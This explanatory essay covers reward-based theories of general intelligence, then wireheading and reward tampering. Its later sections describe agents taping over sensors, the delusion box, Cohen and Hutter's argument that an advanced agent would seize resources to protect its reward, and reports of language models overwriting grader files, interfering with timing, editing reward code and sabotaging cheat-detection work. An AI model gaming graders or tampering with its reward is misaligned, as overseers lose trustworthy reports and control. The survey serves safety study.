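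Suppose there were only three environments: two simple games with complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. A chess program that scores 1 at chess and 0 at the other games has a Υ of 1/1024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that scores 0.5 at each of the simple games and 0 at chess has a Υ of 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation.

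Planning ahead also raises an agent's measured intelligence. In one example environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide or climb it. If it starts at step 1, resting for two steps earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding down earns 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever, because climbing earns nothing until it slides down.

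AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score, Υ, by construction. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the measure difficult to turn into a practical test.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They accept that a sensible preference for simplicity can end badly. In their example, a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, if you say "yes" to each. After twelve notes, saying "yes" again is clearly the intelligent choice, even if he secretly plans to shoot you for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason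 for the weights. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI's do, although Legg and Hutter expect reasonable machines to differ by only a few bits.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

The measure describes what a general agent can do but not how an agent could become general. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) replaces Legg and Hutter's set of environments with a single complex one, and argues that maximising a single reward there could be enough to produce general intelligence. The argument has four main premises.

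1. A reward can represent a wide variety of goals. This is weaker than the reward hypothesis, which covers all goals.
2. In a rich environment, even a simple reward demands many abilities. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.
3. The choice of reward matters little. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would need many of the same abilities.
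4. An agent can learn to maximise reward by trial and error. Any ability that its environment repeatedly demands should then appear in its behaviour.

Silver and colleagues intend the second premise to mean that an agent can develop abilities nobody rewarded directly. The premise would be trivial if it meant only that a designer can obtain almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

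The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them together and discovered new opening sequences. The same method also worked for chess and shogi.

The fourth premise is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how quickly such agents learn. *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay on the technology site TechTalks, calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless and objects that its supporters repeat it without specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University present the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching problem. The essay's criticism is strongest against the second premise. If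 an environment rewards only agents with memory, a high-scoring agent has memory, but this follows from the description of the environment. It doesn't show that a real learning algorithm would reach a high score, which AlphaZero demonstrates only for board games.

### One number for several goals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the use of a single number. They point out that adding up several goals with fixed weights can make some good compromises impossible to select. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants both a clean floor and a quiet house, and the robot has three options for each day:

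| Policy | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all day | 10 | 0 |
| Stay still | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep slowly | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, vacuuming scores 10w, staying still scores 10(1 − w) and sweeping scores 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes sweeping the best policy. Alternating between vacuuming and staying still would average 5 on both goals, but that doesn't help an owner who wants some cleanliness and some quiet every day.

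A defender can reply that the score need not be a weighted sum. If the robot receives the smaller of the day's two totals, sweeping scores 4 and the others score 0. The score is still a single number, but the robot now has to keep track of both totals.

Strict priorities are harder to handle. Suppose the owner wants no increase in the risk of injury, whatever the gain in cleanliness. If the robot loses 1,000 points for an injury and earns 1 for a clean step, it will accept an extra injury risk of 1 in 2,000 to gain one clean step. A larger penalty reduces the risk it will accept, but never to zero. A strict priority violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function can represent it over all gambles. But people accept small risks of injury whenever they drive to a shop, so a designer might not want a priority this strict.

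Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards adapts faster. If the robot has learned how well each policy cleans and how quiet it is, it can choose a different policy as soon as the owner has a baby and quiet becomes more important. A robot that has seen only the combined score has to learn the new trade-off from experience.

Evidence from animals seems to support Vamplew and colleagues' case that a single reward is not enough for general intelligence. Hunger, thirst and pain operate on different time scales, and the value the brain assigns to food depends on how hungry the animal is. Dopamine, which may look like a single reward signal, mainly reflects the difference between expected and actual reward. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution produced all these drives while selecting for reproductive success alone. An artificial agent trained on one reward could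 similarly develop several internal ones, but they think building these in is more practical.

Silver and colleagues describe methods for several objectives as special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. This is mathematically correct, but Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that some single reward can produce intelligence, and a goal that no single number can express doesn't show that this is impossible. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, but dispute that it is enough for the full range of human language or for adapting to new tasks.

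Their safety objection doesn't depend on this dispute. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Even if a simple reward can produce an agent that can build a company to collect pebbles, collecting pebbles will still be the agent's only goal.

### What the environment contributes

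Another objection is that the abilities attributed to reward come mostly from a rich environment. The pebble collector has to learn about tides only because pebbles lie on beaches. If the agent could get the same +1 by pressing a button that released a pebble, it would learn only to press the button.

Silver and colleagues accept that the environment shapes which abilities an agent develops, but argue that the natural world is complex enough for some kind of intelligence to emerge whatever the details, just as children acquire sophisticated abilities in every culture. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Silver and colleagues themselves note that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. They regard evolution as another process that maximises a reward, in this case reproductive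 success, but an engineer would have to reproduce its results in some other way.

A complex environment also isn't enough if the score doesn't depend on its complexity. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. The cleaning robot's tape has the same effect, however complicated the house is. The second premise therefore holds only if the agent has no easy route to a high score.

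### Sparse rewards and limited computing power

An agent learns little about how to earn a reward it rarely receives. If a task requires 20 correct choices, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Until its first success, it has no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can learn which observations tend to come before a reward and treat them as early signs of success. It can also learn to predict its observations or watch how other agents behave. These answers are reasonable, but they change the role of reward. Reward still defines the agent's goal, but much of what the agent learns comes from the rest of its input.

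A related objection is that AIXI shows only what an agent could do with unlimited computation. Silver and colleagues don't rely on AIXI, and assume an agent with limited memory and computing power. They argue that such an agent has to learn what its own life demands because it can't hold all the knowledge that every possible life could require. A person, for example, might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might hunt or farm. This explains why a limited agent would benefit from learning, but AIXI's theorems don't guarantee that it will learn enough.

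### Rewards from the consequences of actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton applied these ideas to large language models, which learn mainly from human-written text. They argue that people have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong agent, so future agents should learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years rather than in short conversations.

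The proposal in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" depends on grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. If a person rates a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can't discover recipes that are better than the rater realises. It can discover them if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and hours of sleep as rewards, and a language tutor could use exam results.

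Silver and Sutton concede that pursuing one such signal doesn't seem to produce an assistant that people can direct towards whatever they want. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction would then be used to correct the network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

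This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because the combination of signals can change with the user's wishes. But a grounded reward is still a number computed from inputs. The assistant receives a step count from a wristband, and the count also rises if the user shakes the wristband while sitting down. The user's feedback could correct this if the user notices.

### Why agents with many goals need a world model

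Silver and Sutton also suggest that agents should learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Many successful agents have no explicit world model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach enough different goals must still have learned a world model.

The agent receives a goal along with its other inputs. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the tap", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. At δ = 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's chance. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state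 to any other.

The proof shows how to recover the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose we don't know that the cleaning robot succeeds on 80 per cent of its attempts to clean a dirty floor. We ask it to make ten attempts and to choose between two goals. It must turn left first if it is aiming for k successes or fewer, and right first if it is aiming for more than k. With a success rate of 0.8, the probability of seven or fewer successes is 0.32, and the probability of eight or fewer is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore turns right when k = 7 and left when k = 8. We can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 0.8, even though we have only watched which way the robot turns.

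If p is the true probability of a transition between two states, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.006 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. But it may know little about very rare events, because the error can be large compared with a tiny p.

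Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no such model. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to succeed, so a given probability could still have any value.

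### What the theorem implies for agents with one score

An agent trained on one score doesn't automatically meet the theorem's conditions. A robot that always cleans would behave the same way whether cleaning worked 80 or 60 per cent of the time, since both are much better than leaving the floor alone, so an observer couldn't infer the success rate from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the whole model requires the agent's policy for several goals.

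If Silver and colleagues are right that maximizing one reward in a rich environment requires achieving many smaller goals, an agent trained on that reward might need a world model too. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only agents that accept goals from outside. Silver and Sutton's assistant would come closer to meeting this condition, since users could give it many different goals. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

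The result also depends on whether the goals concern states or inputs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world, if δ is below 1/2. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still concern the hidden states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the more achievable goal, although it may never find out whether it succeeded.

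Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern observations can instead be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The cleaning robot, for example, would not need to know whether it was in House A or House B, since its inputs are the same in both. In the extreme case where every observation is identical, the agent needs to learn nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world such an agent must know in less extreme cases.

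### Text prediction first, reinforcement learning afterwards

The strongest general systems of 2026 learned from human writing as well as reward. Their developers first trained a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of this writing, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the network's predictions didn't affect the text that came next, so it didn't have to choose actions for their consequences.

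This order avoids much of the problem with sparse rewards. A thousand words of text give the network feedback on about a thousand predictions, while a pass or fail mark on a thousand-word answer gives it only one result. Prediction also gives reinforcement learning a better starting point because, as the policy-gradient example showed, training strengthens an action only as often as the agent already tries it. If a network solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can build on that success, but a network that writes random characters would almost never earn a reward.

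Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction alone isn't enough, because it doesn't tell an agent which action to choose. They also doubted that an agent could learn everything from a fixed collection of data. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained only on human reasoning will inherit the mistakes in that reasoning. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and it would have needed experiments to do better.

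AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, shows how much reinforcement learning can add. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These counts don't measure how much of AlphaProof's ability came from each source, and the proof checker provided an unusually reliable reward.

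These systems support the claim that reward can take an agent beyond the examples people give it, but they don't show that reward could have produced the same general abilities without human text. AlphaZero comes closer to testing whether it could, because it learned by playing against itself, but it had a simulator with fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind didn't move from simulations to the real world, where problems are open-ended and rewards often seem ill-defined.

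## When the agent can alter its own inputs

An agent wireheads when it gets a high score by altering its inputs, its reward signal or its scoring function instead of doing the intended task. The word comes from an experiment on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. A rat could push a bar to send a current through a wire into the part of its brain that *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the reward centre. This raised the rat's reward without bringing food or anything else that normally comes with a reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) notes that people with electrode implants have also stimulated themselves compulsively.

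A capable agent might find a way to control its own reward signal. An agent with an input-based utility function has no reward signal to control, but it might still be able to control the inputs that the function scores.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this kind of control with a hypothetical device called the delusion box. They start with an agent like AIXI and divide its environment into an inner environment, which stands for the rest of the world, and the box. Each action also has two parts, a program dₜ for the box to run and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The inner environment responds with an input, and the program turns this into the input that the agent receives:

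(input received) = dₜ(input from the inner environment)

The delusion box starts with a program that passes every input through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, and the inner environment can't interfere. The robot's tape is a crude delusion box that can run only one program, which always outputs 1.

The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to assign the existence of a box a high enough probability for their arguments to hold. This is a large assumption, since AIXI can stop exploring before it has tried everything.

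They then compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions:

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each input | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that satisfy a fixed goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next input | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the environment | Not consistently |

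### The threshold for a reward-seeking agent

Let p be P(DB), the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects without using one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 per step, and if not, it gets at least 0. The plan is worth at least p per step.
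2. Suppose the agent never uses the box. If the box exists, the agent gets r per step, and if not, it gets at most 1. This plan is worth at most pr + (1 − p).
3. Using the box is therefore better whenever p > pr + 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r).

The cleaning robot has an average reward of 0.8, so it will use the box once p exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. For an agent that earns nothing without the box, the threshold is 0.5. As r approaches 1, the threshold does too, because the agent gains less from using the box.

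The threshold is the latest point at which the agent will switch, because the derivation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. If the robot would earn 0.8 by cleaning whether or not the box exists, it will switch when p exceeds 0.8.

The threshold falls much further if the robot can try the box once and go back to cleaning if it fails. Suppose a try takes one step, earns no reward during that step, and immediately shows the robot whether it worked. With m steps left, trying has an expected reward of (m − 1)(0.8 + 0.2p) and cleaning has an expected reward of 0.8m, so the robot should try when p exceeds 4/(m − 1). With 101 steps left, the threshold is 4 per cent.

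The inequality follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the agent will ever come to believe that the box exists. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments". They expect, but don't prove, that learning agents will end up behaving like agents that already know the environment.

They compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, but say that, unlike a drug user, it can still reason and receive information. It only has to overwrite the reward, so the rest of its input can still come from the world.

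### Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its inputs satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If satisfying the goal without the box takes L steps, doing so is worth 2^(−L). If the box can produce a satisfying sequence of inputs in n steps, using it is worth at least p × 2^(−n). The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 2^(n−L). When the goal takes 12 steps without the box and two with it, this threshold is 2^(−10), or less than one in a thousand.

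Impatience makes this threshold low, but the box is useful to the agent only because its goal is defined over its inputs. If its utility function took account of how those inputs arose, the agent would gain nothing from false ones.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. Ring and Orseau argue that it will learn that it has a delusion box before it understands the rest of its environment. A predictor makes about −log₂ P errors while learning an environment with prior probability P, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−100), the agent will make about 100 errors while learning it. But many possible environments contain a delusion box. If their combined probability is 2^(−20), about 20 errors are enough for the agent to learn that it has one. It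 can then program the box to repeat a single input and never make another error. This argument is based on the number of errors and doesn't calculate the value of using the box or of continuing to learn the environment.

A prediction-seeking cleaning robot would be a poor cleaner even without tape, because it can predict more accurately by leaving the floor alone. Its best accuracy is 80 per cent while it cleans (always predicting 1) and 90 per cent if it leaves the floor alone (always predicting 0), and with tape it can reach 100 per cent.

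The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, so they lose information about the world that the reward-seeker keeps.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit the history h. The agent counts this utility only at a single time step, a fixed number of steps ahead.

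For example, suppose the agent knows that it has a delusion box and considers eight inner environments equally likely. If each unaltered observation rules out half of them, three observations reduce ρ(h) from 1 to 1/8. If the agent instead programs the box to show a constant image, all eight hypotheses predict that image, so ρ(h) stays at 1 and the agent learns nothing.

Ring and Orseau claim only that an ideal version of this agent will not consistently use the box, so it might still use it occasionally. This version already knows what its actions will lead to but still gets utility for ruling out hypotheses under the original prior. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general agent. However, a knowledge-seeker would care about whether the floor was clean only as a source of information.

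### The noisy television

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it can predict what the box will output. It has no such reason to avoid a source of random inputs. Ring and Orseau treat every environment as a deterministic program, so each toss of a fair coin rules out the programs that predicted the other side. An agent that watched a coin forever would keep reducing ρ(h) but learn nothing useful.

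Trained agents showed a similar weakness in 2018. Researchers often give an agent a "curiosity" reward equal to its own prediction error, so that it explores places it doesn't yet understand. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing channels kept producing reward, and it took much longer to learn to reach the goal. These agents were rewarded for prediction error rather than for knowledge as Ring and Orseau define it, but noise counts as something to learn under both measures.

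Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had already proposed a remedy in 2013, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent maximises expected information gain, which measures how much the next input x is likely to change its beliefs about which environment ν it is in:

Σₓ P(x) Σ_ν P(ν | x) log₂ [ P(ν | x) / P(ν) ]

If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, a toss doesn't change P(ν), so every logarithm is zero and the agent gains no information. But if a light is equally likely to be stuck on or stuck off, the agent gains one bit of information by looking at it, even though the light is no harder to predict than the toss.

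Exact information gain is impractical to compute for large neural networks, so later methods used substitutes. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for its errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on the current image. That output depends only on the image, so the errors shrink as similar images recur, but an endless supply of unfamiliar images can still attract the agent. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov and colleagues rewarded observations that were many steps away from those in the agent's memory, so the agent earns nothing for changing a television channel, which takes only one step.

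### An ambiguity that experience can't remove

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent comes to believe the delusion box exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to find out for itself whether it can alter its inputs.

In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the display through a camera and receives the number as its reward. All its experience so far is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which rules out the number on the box as the reward. From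 then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

The designer meant the box's number to be the goal, but no experiment can favour that hypothesis over the other, because the agent's reward always equals what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it refers to. If a person sends a reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied the person.

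The argument has six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends each one and considers how it could fail.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person. Critics object that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward, so it need not ask where reward comes from. Cohen accepts that an agent could master chess just by trying to win. But if an agent gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games, it has to use the rewards to discover what counts as success, and Cohen argues that this amounts to pursuing reward. Critics also point out that people don't generally pursue their brain's reward signal. Cohen replies that people have innate drives as well as learned ones.
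2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. A designer could avoid this with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions in some trusted set instead of always taking the best one. A penalty for departing from human behaviour could have a similar effect. Cohen agrees that these methods might work, but expects them to limit an agent that could otherwise outperform people.
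3. The agent has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever played chess might have such a bias, because a world made of chess is much simpler than one that contains a computer simulating it. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a model of physical things anyway, including cameras and computers.
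4. A test that separates the hypotheses is possible and costs little under either of them. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may find any test too expensive, and an agent that stops learning can't benefit from one. Cohen expects most developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. One way to break this assumption is to seal the agent and its operator in a room until the end of each episode, with tripwires that end the episode early if anything threatens the seal. Cohen has designed an agent for this arrangement, but doubts that many developers would go to the trouble.
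6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any game it is possible to win. The agent needs this ability if people try to stop it. One could object that no agent will ever be that capable. Cohen treats this as a question about whether anyone will build such an agent, since the argument concerns only agents that could take over the world.

The video-game reply to the first objection is good evidence about unfamiliar tasks, where an agent has little else to go on. Cohen argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful would at least consider it elsewhere. But an agent that has cleaned floors for years might consider it and still keep cleaning. The argument for trained agents seems weakest here, whereas AIXI satisfies the first assumption by construction.

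The objections show that designers could build agents that break at least one of the six assumptions, but Cohen's conclusion requires only one capable agent that satisfies them all. In the essay, Cohen supposes that at least ten groups run advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that each of these agents breaks at least one assumption. This personal estimate is deliberately optimistic.

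Computing the reward from a camera image instead of sending it as a number doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen notes that the agent would then have the same reason to interfere with the images.

### What an agent does once it controls its reward

Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* that a self-rewarding agent would keep acting to secure its future reward. By this argument, a wireheading agent may not be harmless. Once the robot has taped its lens, it gets the highest possible score at every step, but it would still act to keep getting that score.

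Suppose the tape has a 1 per cent chance of falling off at each step, after which the robot scores nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the taped lens is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17. If the robot can use stronger tape and cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the value rises to 9.91. Cutting it to 0.01 per cent raises the value to 9.99, and the maximum is 10. Each reduction in risk adds some value, though less than the one before. Nothing else the robot can do would raise its score, so it might keep adding tape, lock the door or stop its owner from coming near the camera.

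In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter extend this reasoning to an agent powerful enough to compete with humanity for resources. The agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so they conclude that it would try to take all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none for people.

The size of this incentive depends on the agent's horizon and on how much reward it must give up for the protection. In the example above, reducing the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent gains the agent only 0.08, so it would not give up a full step of reward to do so. An agent that cared equally about the next billion steps would make that trade. The conclusion about humanity therefore requires an agent that plans over very long periods and could win the competition.

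### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Wireheading covers several kinds of interference, and a defence against one may not work against another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that computes the reward, its output or the feedback that trains it. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

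They illustrate both in a simple grid, where an agent should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. In the version with a changeable reward function, the agent can step on two tiles to switch the rewards for each rock and each diamond between +1 and −1. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. In the version with changeable inputs, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and one tile adds a fake diamond to its view. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

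Tampering with inputs is hard to define precisely. When the cleaning robot tapes a picture over its lens, the camera still works and shows what is in front of it, and only the relationship between the image and the floor has changed. That relationship also changes when the robot turns around, which nobody would call tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to the features that matter for the task and the range of variation the designer intended.

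An agent can also get an undeserved reward without tampering if the reward function is wrong. Majha and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect points and never finished the race. Similarly, the robot that opened the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiments hadn't interfered with Robometer or its images.

Everitt and colleagues find where an agent might have an incentive to tamper by drawing a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it can directly affect. Influencing something can raise the reward only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through that thing to the reward, so without such a path the agent has no incentive to influence it. Even with a path, the agent may not have an incentive.

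Majha and colleagues use similar diagrams to identify six kinds of wireheading. An agent can replace a signal (a reward, an observation or a belief) or the process that produces it. The table applies their categories to the cleaning robot.

| Target | What the robot could do | When this can raise its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored score with the maximum | Whenever it can reach the signal |
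| Reward function | Make a reading of 0 score as much as a 1 | Whenever it can reach the function |
| Observation signal | Hold a picture in front of the lens | When the reward depends on observations |
| Observation process | Reprogram the camera to report every floor as clean | When the reward depends on observations |
| Belief | Edit its stored estimate that the floor is clean | When the reward depends on beliefs |
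| Belief updating | Treat every observation as evidence of a clean floor | When the reward depends on beliefs |

They tested the first four kinds with approximate versions of AIXI in grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agents could look for a square that dispensed rewards or step on a blue tile that triggered one kind of wireheading. Agents with limited planning sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently used it. In the version that replaced the reward signal, the tile gave about 10¹⁶ points per step, far more than the agent could earn otherwise, so the result confirms that the planner can find the tile but doesn't test a close decision like the robot's choice between 0.8 and 1.

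Majha and colleagues also conjecture that every case of misalignment is either wireheading or the exploitation of a flawed reward function. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin seems to be a counterexample, because its training reward was correct and it didn't interfere with anything.

### Trained models that act on their graders

Language models that write and run code now provide real examples of tampering. The program that grades their work often runs on the same computer, where they may be able to read or change it. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on one set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks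 because the model could see the whole scoring function. In one task, the model was asked to make a program faster. Its code found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

Other researchers have built experiments to provoke this behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of games, for example by overwriting the file that stored the pieces' positions.

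These rates come from situations where cheating was unusually easy or honest success was very hard, so they don't show how often models tamper in ordinary use. They also can't show whether a model that cheated was aiming for a high score.

Direct changes to the reward function were much rarer in an earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent.

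Learning to cheat a grader can also affect other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked, and it learned to use them. When they later asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

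In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, their aim was similar to that of the agent with the sheet of paper, which first has to find out what its reward depends on.

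## Scoring what the inputs are evidence of

The cleaning robot gains from taping its lens because its score counts readings of 1. The designer could instead treat each reading as evidence about the floor and score the robot on the probability that the floor is clean. A reading of 1 would then count in full if the lens is bare and very little if it is taped. The robot still receives only inputs, and its score is still a function of its history, but that function now accounts for how the inputs were produced.

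### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

*Learning What to Value* defines an agent with a utility function of this kind. At step k, the observation-utility maximiser chooses

aₖ = arg max(a) Σ(h) U(h) P(h | hₖ₋₁, a)

The sum is over every complete history h that begins with the history so far, hₖ₋₁, followed by the action a. P is the probability the agent assigns to each of these histories if it takes a now.

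Dewey argues that such an agent will not tamper with its sensors. Tampering shows up in the history, and a well-designed U assigns little value to what the sensors report afterwards. The agent uses U to compare plans before it acts, so it can tell that tampering would gain it nothing.

For the robot, let U(h) be the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the floor was clean given the history:

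| What the history records | Camera reading | Probability that the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning with a bare lens | 1 | 1 |
| Cleaning with a bare lens | 0 | 0 |
| Putting on the tape | 0 | 0.1 |
| Doing nothing with a taped lens | 1 | 0.1 |

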